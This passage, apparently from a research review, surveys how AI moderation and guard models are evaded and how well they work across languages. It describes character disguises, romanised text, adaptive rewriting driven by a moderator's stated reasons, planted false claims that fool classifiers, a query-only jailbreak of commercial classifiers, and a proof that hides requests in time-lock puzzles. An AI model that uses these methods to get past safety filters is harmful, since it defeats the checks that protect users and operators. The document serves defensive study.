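*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested disguises of this sort on 980 Chinese messages from earlier datasets. The researchers altered characters by splitting them into parts or by replacing parts with look-alikes from other scripts. They altered the words that mattered most to the verdict, the words around them, or both. Twelve models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then judged each message with and without the changes. All the models received the messages as text, and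 those that could read images also received them as pictures.

Over 176,916 paired evaluations, the disguises raised the share of harmful messages that the models missed by 6.1 percentage points and the false positive rate by 4.7 points. When the models had judged the original text correctly, they also judged the disguised version correctly 75.7% of the time. Two human annotators identified 99% of 572 altered characters, but they saw each character on its own rather than in a message, and the researchers had already removed alterations they considered unrecognisable.

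Accuracy over the four possible labels fell by only 5.0 points, less than the share of decisions kept would suggest, because some wrong decisions became right. On a balanced subset, the models started with an accuracy of about 65%. Losing 24.3% of those correct decisions would lower accuracy by about 16 points, so about 11 points' worth of errors must have become correct answers. Disguising a message therefore made the verdicts less predictable as well as less accurate, though the disguise didn't cause every change, since language models sometimes change their verdict on an unaltered message.

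Changing the surrounding words harmed accuracy only somewhat less than changing the important ones. Models kept 81.6% of their correct decisions when only the surrounding words changed, 77.3% when only the important words changed and 68.3% when both did. A filter that checks only offensive words for disguise would therefore miss some of the changes that cause errors.

Warning the models that the text might contain deliberately altered characters raised by only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points the share of correct decisions they kept. Showing them a picture instead of text raised that share from 76.2% to 80.7% for look-alikes from other scripts, but lowered it from 83.6% to 78.1% for characters split into parts. Only ten of the models could read pictures, so the comparison is approximate.

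Better reading alone wouldn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues asked each model to report what it saw, reconstruct the original message and give a verdict. In 27% to 39% of cases, depending on how strictly they compared the texts, the model recovered the message well enough but still gave the wrong label. Some of these errors reflect disagreement about the rule. Two people who independently labelled all 980 messages often disagreed before settling on final labels.

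### Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters

Millions of people write Arabic or Hindi in Latin letters without trying to evade a filter. The Arabic version, often called Arabizi, spread because early phones didn't properly support the Arabic script. In *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026) surveyed 189 Arabic speakers in 2025 about why some of them still use it. The most common reasons were that it is faster to type, avoids switching keyboards when mixing languages, and suits informal messages. A few people in Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia typed Arabic only this way. Others objected to it, and more respondents had reduced their use than increased it. The respondents were largely researchers, students and people interested in AI, so the survey can't be used to estimate how common Arabizi is.

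Arabizi has no standard spelling. Keleg and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 69 spellings of the everyday phrase for "God willing" in Algerian comments. These writers weren't trying to evade anything, yet they used more variants than the 40 or so per tag that Instagram users invented to escape a restriction.

It also uses digits for sounds that English and French lack. *7abibi* means "my love", with 7 for a breathy "h". A filter built for English treats a digit inside a word as leet speak. A substitution table that replaces 7 with "t" would produce *tabibi*, Arabic for "my doctor".

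Writing in Latin letters can also give words from unrelated languages the same spelling. *Matar* can mean "rain" or "airport" in Arabizi, "peas" in romanized Hindi and "to kill" in Spanish. If a service adds the Spanish verb to a list it applies to all users, it will also block Arabic weather reports and Indian recipes that contain this spelling. The Arabic and Hindi words would not match the list entry if they were written in their own scripts.

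Tests of moderation filters on Arabizi are hard to find. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) describes even the broader topic of how Arabic models handle deliberately altered text as very understudied. Assoudi (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model*, compared commercial moderation services on Moroccan Arabic, but first removed every comment written mostly in Latin letters, so the results don't show how the services handle such comments. On the remaining comments, the OpenAI and Mistral services caught about 47% of the toxic ones. Claude 3 Haiku caught 94% but also flagged roughly 60% of the acceptable ones. The classifier that performed best belongs to a company Assoudi founded.

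There is slightly more evidence on Hinglish, which uses Latin letters for its Hindi words as well as its English ones. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* cites a 2024 study in which the best language model given no training examples classified only 54 of 100 Hinglish YouTube comments correctly. *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026) warns against relying on an English toxicity score for such text. Its system, ToxGate, learns when to use an English score, a score for abuse in Indian languages and a set of severity rules. When the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, 88.3% of the messages it ranked as riskiest were abusive, compared with 84.6% for an ordinary classifier.

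Neither result shows how much of the difficulty comes from the Latin letters, because neither compares the same messages in both scripts. The best test of that kind concerns Bangla, a relative of Hindi with its own script. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, took 2,049 requests to chatbots, about two thirds of them unsafe, and had software rewrite each one in Latin letters and in a mixture of languages. Six language models and three guard models then judged them. The table shows the share of unsafe requests that each would have let through:

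| System | Bangla script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 60.7% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 61.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 54.4% |
| TigerLLM | 47.6% | 67.4% |
| Average of the six language models | 47.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% |

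The language models let through almost half of the unsafe requests even in Bangla script, so the alphabet is only part of the problem. The increase in miss rate with Latin letters also varies greatly between models. The average increase is 16 points, but it falls to 12 without Command A+, and Gemma 4's miss rate barely changes. A guard model that supports a language may support only one way of writing it. IndicGuard, built for Indian languages, did best of all the systems on Bangla script, but its miss rate doubled when the same requests appeared in Latin letters.

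Kabir and colleagues also trained a small classifier on all three forms of the requests, and it missed fewer than 1% of unsafe requests in either script. This result calls for the same caution as the KOTOX result, because one program produced the Latin spellings for both training and testing, while real users spell words in their own ways. The safe requests were also easy to recognise, because more than 80% of them were customer complaints made from product reviews, which have little in common with requests for help with a crime.

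Other studies found that some models handle Latin letters better. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b understood 96% of a set of Bangla insults in Latin letters and 79% in Bangla script. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) compared five models' verdicts on Urdu posts and on their English translations. The verdicts differed least when the Urdu was in Latin letters. Everyday spoken Urdu is close to Hindi, so the result is relevant to Hindi too. But the posts in Latin letters came from different datasets, which may have been easier, and a model that gives the same wrong answer for both versions counts as consistent. The researchers call the pattern suggestive. Understanding an insult also isn't the same as flagging it, so neither study directly contradicts the Bangla test.

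The Latin alphabet itself is probably not what makes romanised text difficult for models. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) trained language models from scratch on Arabic and Hindi that software had converted to Latin letters, and these models did about as well as models trained on the original scripts. Most models are trained on much less romanised text, with less regular spelling than the software produces. Romanised text also tends to break into more tokens than text in the original script. In the tokeniser of one Indian model, described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), Hindi takes 1.66 times as many tokens in Latin letters as in its own script.

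One remedy is to convert the message back to its usual script before judging it. *Script Gap* (2025) tested this by having models sort real health messages in Indian languages by urgency. According to *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), models scored 5 to 12 F1 points lower on the messages in Latin letters. When GPT-4o converted those messages to the native script, scores came within about 1.5 points of those for messages originally written in that script. Translating into English helped less. The test did not include deliberately disguised messages. A moderation service would have to pay for an extra model call on each romanised message. It would also need to recognise the language before converting the message, which is difficult when the whole message is *matar*.

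Wang and colleagues advise against treating odd spelling as a warning sign in Chinese, though it would be much easier, and treating Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters) as one works no better. Suppose 1% of messages on an Arabic service are abusive, and 40% of abusive messages are in Latin letters, compared with 20% of acceptable ones. Out of 100,000 messages, 400 abusive and 19,800 acceptable ones would then be in Latin letters. If a filter flagged them all, about 98% of the flagged messages would be acceptable.

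## How much protection remains when users adapt to the moderator?

A moderator gives much less protection against users who can react to its decisions than a fixed test suggests. In the most direct measurement so far, from August 2026, seven large language models caught about 62% of a set of disguised Chinese posts in their original, human-written form. Software then rewrote the posts over twelve rounds in response to the models' decisions, and by the end only about 20% of the attempts failed. Few real users have all the advantages this software had, and a service can withhold some of them.

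### Why repeated tries matter

A fixed test can overstate how well a filter works against users who keep trying. If a filter lets through 10% of disguised messages and each try is independent, a user has a 27% chance of getting a message past it within three tries and a 72% chance within twelve. To keep that chance below 10% over twelve tries, the filter would have to let through less than 0.9% of single tries.

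The result depends heavily on the assumption that tries are independent. If the filter passes one message in ten and blocks the rest however the user rewrites them, twelve tries succeed no more often than one. If the user instead learns from each block, so that the chance of passing starts at 10% and rises by two percentage points with each rewrite, at least one of twelve tries passes 94% of the time. A fixed test would show a 10% pass rate in both of these cases, as it would if tries were independent.

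A fixed test can also understate evasion because it averages over disguises, while an adaptive user keeps the one that works. If nine out of ten readable disguises pass 5% of the time and the tenth passes 80% of the time, a test that uses all ten equally would give an average pass rate of 12.5%, but a user who finds the tenth would succeed 80% of the time. This is probably one reason the disguises in SinoGlyphBench, which were chosen in advance, raised the share of missed messages by only 6.1 percentage points.

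### Twelve rounds of rewriting

Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, measured what happens when the disguise can change. The team, most of whom work for the Chinese technology company Alibaba, started with 5,002 real posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them. The posts include abuse, pornography, spam, gambling or fraud, and adverts that try to draw customers elsewhere. Software sorted them into 229 groups of similar posts, with at most 25 in each. Every round then had four steps:

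1. A language model rewrites all the posts in a group, following one shared strategy.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a written reason.
3. A language model compares each rewrite with the original and scores from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning has survived.
4. A language model reads the verdicts and reasons and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it does better across the group.

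DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a 2025 model, performed every step except the moderation. An attempt counted as a success if the rewrite passed the moderator and scored at least 3 for meaning, so incomprehensible rewrites counted as failures.

The table shows the share of posts that got past each moderator. The last column covers abusive posts only and averages over groups.

| Moderator | Posts as written | After 12 rounds | Abusive posts after 12 rounds |
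|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

The original posts already contained disguises that people had invented, so the first column gives results for a fixed test on disguised messages. Adapting to the moderator added another 42 percentage points, mostly in the early rounds.

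The 80.3% isn't directly comparable with the 72% calculated above, which counts a user as successful if any of twelve tries passes. Jian and colleagues report the share of posts that pass under the strategy each group ended up with, and a high rate is harder to achieve on that measure.

Pornography was the easiest category to get past the moderators, at 91.7%, and abuse was the hardest. This may be because an advert or a sexual offer can be very indirect and still attract customers, while an insult has to be recognizable as one.

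Evasion succeeded even more often against three small open models, averaging 91.2% across their original and retrained versions. The retraining used 5,000 labelled posts from a real moderation platform, half of them harmful. It lowered the success rate against one model from 92.2% to 89.1%, but the rate rose slightly against the other two. Training on disguised Korean helped far more in the KOTOX experiment, where the test sentences followed the same rules as the training sentences, whereas here the rewriting model could produce new kinds of rewrites.

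### What the 80% means

The team deliberately collected posts that had already fooled a platform's moderation. This made the test unusually hard, so the result doesn't show that four out of five harmful posts get past these models. The choice of posts affects the miss rate before rewriting more than the increase afterwards. In one group of gambling adverts, the models missed none of the posts as written and an average of 85.7% after rewriting.

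The instructions also leniently told the moderators to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient, to avoid blocking ordinary users. Jian and colleagues point out that the same instructions applied before and after rewriting, so leniency alone can't explain the increase. It could still explain part of it, because disguising a post is meant to make the evidence look insufficient. A stricter rule might have caught more of the rewrites, but with more false positives.

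The study didn't measure false positives, so the table doesn't reliably show which model is best. The four Chinese models may have done worse than the three American ones because they were less likely to flag unclear posts.

It is also uncertain whether people would understand the rewrites. Human reviewers checked 438 that had passed a moderator. They considered 84% of those the model judge had accepted as still harmful to be harmful, and 77% of those it had rejected. If these rates apply to the average success rate of 80.3%, the true figure lies between about 67% and 82%, depending on how many of the failed rewrites had passed the moderator but been rejected by the judge. The average is therefore not necessarily a lower bound, although Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rates are.

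Even this range may be too high for ordinary readers, who see only the rewrite. The model judge saw each rewrite beside the original, and the initial rewriting instructions required only that someone who knew the original could see the connection. In the Korean study, by contrast, native speakers had to restore the disguised sentences themselves.

The choice of rewriting model mattered more than the choice of moderator. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 37.1% of the original posts, 73.0% of those rewritten by DeepSeek and only 39.9% of those rewritten by Qwen3-32B. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 12.3%, mostly because it refused the task, added warnings or removed the harmful content. Someone who relies on a chatbot that responds this way may therefore do worse than someone who posts the original. But models that comply are easy to obtain, and people can also disguise posts themselves, as the users of Instagram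 and Roblox did.

However, people rarely get as much feedback as the software did. It received the moderator's reasons for every decision, could learn from up to 300 decisions per group, and faced no delays or bans.

### Shorter attacks and messages to the moderator

Moderators remain more effective against attackers who give up sooner. In October 2026, Li and colleagues ran a short automated search for ways to evade two current moderators. The search succeeded on 11 of 50 requests that GPT-6 Astra had blocked and 5 of 50 that Jev had blocked. The difference between the two could be due to chance.

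They also tested users who try to persuade the moderator by putting instructions or false information in the message. On harmful requests, telling a system to ignore its question never worked. Direct instructions and attempts at self-justification got at most 6% of blocked requests past any system.

The same kind of trick worked better on phishing emails, where detection depends on several clues. Jev passed 19% to 29% of the emails it had previously flagged when they included false claims that another system had already checked them. After a short false statement about the email's purpose was added, Llama Guard 3, a classifier trained for safety, also missed 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught.

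A success rate needs a check that the altered requests still ask for the same thing. In these tests, with one added sentence, 56% of the requests GPT-6 Astra had blocked got through, compared with 9% of those Jev had blocked. But the sentence changed the question to why someone might make such a request, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that answering that question isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Filters around a chatbot

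A chatbot's operator can filter both the user's request and the chatbot's reply. If a disguised request gets past the first filter, a second can check the reply, which may be in plain language even when the request was not. A social platform lacks this second check because readers decode disguised posts themselves, so there is no decoded text to filter.

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much such filters help. They disguised 417 harmful requests with ten published attack methods and sent them to seven chatbots, the newest of which was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Six filters checked the requests, and five of them also checked the replies. Nearly every kind of attack could be detected by at least one filter. One of the filters, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, usually let through fewer than 5% of the attacks.

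Checking the model's replies sometimes caught much more than checking users' requests. With one method of disguise, OpenAI's moderation service caught 1% of the requests to GPT-4 Turbo but 53% of the replies.

"At least one filter" is a weak standard, however, because Prompt Guard flagged every harmless request in the test as well as almost every attack. Of the more useful filters, o3 caught 99% of undisguised harmful requests but also flagged 14% of harmless ones, while Llama Guard caught 96% and flagged 6%. Llama Guard was much less reliable under attack, missing between 0% and 48% of harmful requests depending on the method and the chatbot. The harmless requests were deliberately close in topic to the harmful ones, so both filters would probably flag a smaller share of harmless requests in everyday use.

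Protection can be much weaker with a different filter. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) ran 1,097 published attack prompts through two filters. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through, and ShieldGemma, a small guard model from Google, let 79% through. When the filters also checked the replies, about 20% to 23% of the prompts passed both checks with Llama Guard 2, and 66% to 71% did with ShieldGemma. Some of those replies may have been harmless, so these figures aren't rates of successful attack.

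Neither study contradicts the Chinese results, because the attackers weren't adapting to the filters. Most of the methods that Xin and colleagues tested were designed to make a chatbot answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Some rewrite a request many times, but they use the chatbot's replies to guide the changes, not the filter's decisions. The researchers also say that they lacked the resources to run attacks with very large numbers of attempts.

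### Limiting feedback

An operator can make adaptation harder by refusing messages without saying what was wrong with them. Roblox's hash marks showed senders which words had been blocked, and the software in the Chinese test received a full explanation.

A user can practise on a publicly available model and then make a single attempt on the target service. The Chinese test also gives some idea of how much this would help. Jian and colleagues took rewrites that the software had developed against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and submitted them once, unchanged, to the other two models. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% against the model they were developed on and 32% to 37% for posts as people had written them. The rewrites therefore kept roughly 40% to 50% of their advantage over the human-written posts.

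A determined attacker can get past a moderator even when it reveals only whether it flagged a message. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that most earlier automated attacks need more information than that, and presents one that doesn't. AISI used it to find reusable ways past the classifiers guarding Anthropic's models and past OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Human testers had previously spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's system and fully succeeded only once. AISI gave both companies its results before publication, and both have since added defences against this attack.

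If the filter doesn't explain why it blocked a message, people blocked by mistake can't tell what to change and can't easily argue that the decision was unfair.

### Acting on accounts

AISI's attack needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's. AISI spent only a few hundred dollars on computing, but its accounts were exempt from bans. If a service flagged half the queries and closed each account after ten flags, 660,000 queries would use up 33,000 accounts. For this reason, AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of relying on a filter that judges each one separately.

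Account limits do less against insults, because a user may need only a few tries. If each try has a 10% chance of success, a user who makes twelve tries has a 72% chance of getting at least one insult through. Suspending the account after three blocks reduces that to 27%, but a user with four accounts can still make twelve tries, which brings the chance back to 72%.

Retries can matter even more than this calculation suggests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines attackers who spread their requests over identities that the service can't connect. In its benchmark, one defence let through 8.75% of attacks on the first attempt and another let through none. After one retry, both let through about 99%. If the attempts had been independent, the figures would have been 17% and zero.

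A service also has to avoid suspending innocent people. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable messages, and the service suspends anyone after three blocks, however far apart they are. If the errors are independent, 32% of users would be suspended within their first 100 acceptable messages. In practice the errors would fall more heavily on some people, such as those who often mention a minority group whose name makes the filter more likely to block a message. Counting only blocks that come close together, on similar messages, would spare most innocent users and still catch someone who keeps rewriting the same insult.

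### A theoretical limit

Ball and colleagues prove that for some chatbots no filter of a certain kind can work, however well its developers train it. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the chatbot it guards.
- It can't inspect the chatbot's internal workings.
- It must let ordinary requests through, and these vary widely.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working at once.

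Cryptographers have a well-known candidate for such a puzzle. Choose two large prime numbers, p and q, and multiply them to get n. Then take a number r, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by n, and repeat this t times. The answer is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

As far as anyone knows, a person who knows only r and n must do all t squarings in order. The person who chose p and q can first reduce the exponent to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If n has 2,048 binary digits, this shortcut gives the answer in about 4,000 multiplications at most, even when t is a billion.

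In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the locked request from random digits. The attacker uses these digits to make the random choices in generating an ordinary-looking prompt, so the prompt seems innocent as well. The chatbot has enough time to recover the digits, solve the puzzle and obey the request.

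The theorem shows that such a chatbot exists, not that every chatbot behaves this way. The first version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) acknowledges that the model it constructs may behave in a contrived way, but argues that a filter imposed from outside, for instance by a regulator, would have to work for every model, so one exception is enough to rule out a guarantee. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) suggests that the result holds for any filter-based system. The theorem alone doesn't establish that, although much simpler attacks inspired by the theorem have worked on commercial chatbots.

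A second theorem covers filters that check a chatbot's replies, even filters more powerful than the chatbot. It applies when the harm becomes apparent only later, through consequences that the filter can't work out from the text. A business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect might be an example. The theorem doesn't apply to insults, because the reader can see the harm immediately.

The main theorem also doesn't apply to most messages between people, since recipients won't do a billion squarings to decode one. The closest parallel is the group that agrees to use "teapot" as an insult. The 2025 paper includes a related result for an attacker and a chatbot that share a secret, in which even a much more powerful filter fails. People who share a code have the same advantage over a moderator who doesn't know it.

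Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires access to the chatbot's internals and computing resources comparable to the chatbot's own. That is a reasonable requirement for guaranteed protection, but a filter without a guarantee can still be worth having if it stops people who won't make much effort and makes evasion harder for those who will.

The cost of getting past safeguards varies widely between current chatbots. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a reusable way past each of four chatbots' safeguards, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), this cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost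 more than $14,000. These estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and a skilled one could find more ways in. They also reflect all of a chatbot's safeguards, including its training to refuse, and not just its filters. AISI likewise found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past two models released six months apart, but it has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

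## How much worse do filters perform outside English?

In languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Korean, two leading guard models score at most six F1 points lower than in English on a standard test. In ten African languages, general-purpose language models lost 24 points on average, and one guard model lost 43. These figures come from tests on chatbot conversations. In the EU, large social platforms also publish error figures by language, but they are hard to compare.

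### Ten African languages

In January 2026, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested 15 models on conversations in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. They built the test in four steps:

1. They took English questions from a Google-led project in which 155 teachers, lawyers, health workers and other professionals from six African countries had written questions meant to draw harmful answers from a chatbot. One is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them.
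2. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how a chatbot should respond in that country.
3. Other language models wrote two short conversations per question. In one the chatbot keeps to the rules, and in the other it breaks at least one.
4. Google Translate turned the rules and conversations into the African languages.

Each model then judged whether the chatbot had behaved acceptably. The table gives F1 scores with everything in English, with only the conversation translated, and with both the conversation and the rules translated. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

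| Model | All English | Conversation translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.06 | 67.79 | 75.37 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.70 | 30.32 | 41.84 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.22 | 44.50 | 37.61 |
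| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.94 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| Average of seven general-purpose models | 97.5 | 79.9 | 73.1 |

Translating the conversation lowered the two gpt-oss-safeguard models' scores by 12 and 14 points. Translating the rules as well lowered the smaller model's score by another 7 points and the larger one's by another 30, so a bigger model is not always the safer choice. Eleven of the 15 models did better with English rules than with translated ones. The best score with everything translated was 80.59, from DeepSeek-3.1, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

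An F1 score can hide very different behaviour. If half the conversations break the rules, as the design of the test implies, then with recall R and false positive rate F:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + F)

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard's final score of 52 could therefore mean that it caught 35% of violations and flagged nothing by mistake, or that it caught 52% and wrongly flagged 48% of the acceptable conversations, which is barely better than chance. A filter that flagged everything would score 67. NeMoGuard's score of 1.41 is easier to interpret, because NeMoGuard must have caught only about 1% of the violations, whatever its false positive rate.

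PolyGuard's F1 score stays near 60 in all three settings, always below the score of a filter that flags everything. It is therefore not a reliable filter for African languages, even though its score is steady. It missed more violations in English than in the translated conversations, but F1 doesn't show whether it classified the translations more accurately or just flagged more of them.

Part of PolyGuard's difficulty, including its low English score, comes from a mismatch between its training and UbuntuGuard's labels rather than from language. Like CultureGuard, Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard and NeMoGuard, PolyGuard learned a fixed set of harm categories, whereas UbuntuGuard's labels depend on rules written for each question. A chatbot that tells a young smoker not to worry may break those rules without fitting any of PolyGuard's categories. The table therefore can't show whether PolyGuard is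 a worse filter than gpt-oss-safeguard at the job PolyGuard was designed for. For each of these models, it is fairer to compare scores in other languages with the English score.

Qwen3Guard's categories are fixed, but its score rose by 12 points when only the language of the rules changed. The rules therefore seem to have affected its verdicts, which complicates even that comparison.

Machine translation makes the size of the gap uncertain. If Google Translate garbled a rule, a model could apply the garbled version correctly and still get the verdict wrong, which would exaggerate the gap. The researchers reduced this problem by scoring the translations with software and discarding any pair of conversation and rules in which either scored 70% or less. Native speakers of four languages helped set that threshold, but there was only one per language, and each checked 20 pairs.

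The rules translated much worse than the conversations. In Igbo, the average translation score was 92% for conversations and 43% for rules. Only 98 of the 388 test conversations remained in Igbo after filtering, so the English and African-language scores are based on different sets of conversations. Translated text also lacks most of the slang, irregular spelling and switching between languages found in real chats, so the gap on real messages could be larger than in this test.

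The losses varied between the ten languages. When both the rules and the conversations were translated, the larger models misjudged 24% of conversations in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The Nyanja figure comes from only 39 conversations and the Luganda figure from 74, so their order could easily change with a larger sample. When the rules were in English, the error rate was again lowest for Swahili, at 19%, and highest for Ewe, at 41%.

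### Translated tests of guard models

Researchers have been comparing filters across many languages for only a few years. Multilingual HateCheck (Röttger, Vidgen and others, 2022) extended the English HateCheck to ten more languages, with 34 kinds of test case, and covered more languages than any earlier hate speech dataset. To demonstrate the test, the team trained a multilingual classifier, which had serious weaknesses both in languages it had been trained on and in others.

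The usual test for guard models is now PolyGuardPrompts, which PolyGuard's developers released in 2025. It contains about 29,000 requests to chatbots, each paired with a reply, in 17 languages. It is largely translated from English and covers mostly widely used languages. The only ones widely spoken in Africa are Arabic, English, French and Portuguese.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a competing guard model, lists F1 scores by language for PolyGuard and for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard:

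| Language | PolyGuard 7B, requests | Qwen3Guard 8B, requests | PolyGuard 7B, replies | Qwen3Guard 8B, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.9 | 86.7 | 79.1 | 79.9 |
| Spanish | 87.0 | 84.1 | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| Russian | 86.7 | 83.9 | 76.2 | 79.2 |
| Chinese | 85.5 | 83.0 | 77.1 | 78.0 |
| Japanese | 85.5 | 80.8 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| French | 85.5 | 82.7 | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| Arabic | 85.4 | 81.9 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
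| Italian | 84.9 | 83.1 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Korean | 84.1 | 82.3 | 73.8 | 77.2 |

Qwen3Guard labels each message safe, unsafe or controversial. The table uses its loose setting, which lets controversial messages pass. The strict setting raises scores on requests in every language, but English still scores three to four points higher than most others.

Scores are highest in English in every column, but not by much. Qwen3Guard's largest gap is 5.9 points, on Japanese requests, and its gaps on replies are all under three points. These scores may come from Qwen3Guard's own report, so they should count as developers' results. PolyGuard also has an advantage on a test its own developers built.

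On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 28 languages, PolyGuard's results varied more. It scored higher in Russian (89.9) and French (89.1) than in English (87.5), but lower in Indonesian (80.2). Its average across the languages not reported separately was 76.6, about 11 points below English. Testing only major languages would therefore have overstated PolyGuard's reliability.

Newer guard models have higher average scores. *HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026) reports an F1 of 88.0 for its larger model on the PolyGuardPrompts requests, compared with 87.1 for PolyGuard. *HaloGuard 2.0* (November 2026) reports 83.1 on the replies, compared with 78.1 for the best version of Qwen3Guard. The developers ran both tests themselves. A model can also have a high average over 17 languages and still fail in one; it could average 83.1 by scoring 86 in 16 languages and 37 in the other.

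High precision can conceal missed messages in the same way. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 has a precision of about 95% on RTP-LX but a recall of only 29%. A moderator who reviewed only the flagged messages would find few mistakes and might conclude that the filter worked well, because they would never see the 71% of toxic prompts it missed. These figures pool all the languages, so they don't show how much of the problem lies outside English.

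The gaps between major languages are also small compared with the effect of disguising text, which lowered the F1 score of the classifier trained on ordinary Korean by 41 points.

### Tests written without translation

Test messages translated from English keep English topics and phrasing. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *BabelSafe* by having language models write messages directly in 12 languages, including Turkish and Korean, with a separate set for Canadian French. The messages test rules that GPT-5 extracted from local AI laws and guidelines.

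The researchers generated plain requests that break a rule, rewrote them to look like professional or official enquiries, then added text designed to get them past a guard model. They also wrote acceptable requests on the same sensitive topics to measure false positives.

| Guard model | Plain: recall | Plain: false positive rate | Rewritten: recall | Rewritten: false positive rate | Rewritten with added text: recall |
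|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% | 8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% | 43% |
| BabelGuard 7B | 99% | 6% | 97% | 19% | 92% |

Only the last two models received the relevant rule with each message. The others relied on their usual categories, so their low recall is ambiguous in the same way as PolyGuard's score in UbuntuGuard. The table also averages over all the languages, including English, so it doesn't measure a language gap. It is strong evidence that fixed categories miss local rules and that polite official wording helps violations get through.

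Zhao and colleagues give results by language for their own model, BabelGuard, and English has no clear advantage. On plain requests, the F1 score was 96 in English and 95 to 99 in other languages. On rewritten requests, it was 92 in English and 88 to 93 in other languages, including 92 in Turkish and 91 in Korean. On chatbot replies, it was 66 in English and 62 to 68 in other languages.

This is a best case, because the researchers trained BabelGuard on requests in the same languages, written with the same rules and templates. The labels are also less certain for replies, where human annotators agreed with them only 73% of the time, compared with 88% for plain requests.

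The same paper shows how much scores depend on the test procedure. On the PolyGuardPrompts requests, it gives PolyGuard an F1 of 89, close to the 86.9 in *PGuard* (2026). On the replies, it gives PolyGuard 57, but *HaloGuard 2.0* quotes PolyGuard's own paper as reporting 74. On RTP-LX, the score from Zhao and colleagues is the higher one, at 96 compared with an average of 79.5 in *YuFeng-XGuard*. These last two differences, of about 17 points each, are larger than any gap between English and another major language in the table above. An operator should therefore compare languages only within a single test, not an English score from one paper with a Turkish score from another.

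### What platforms report in the EU

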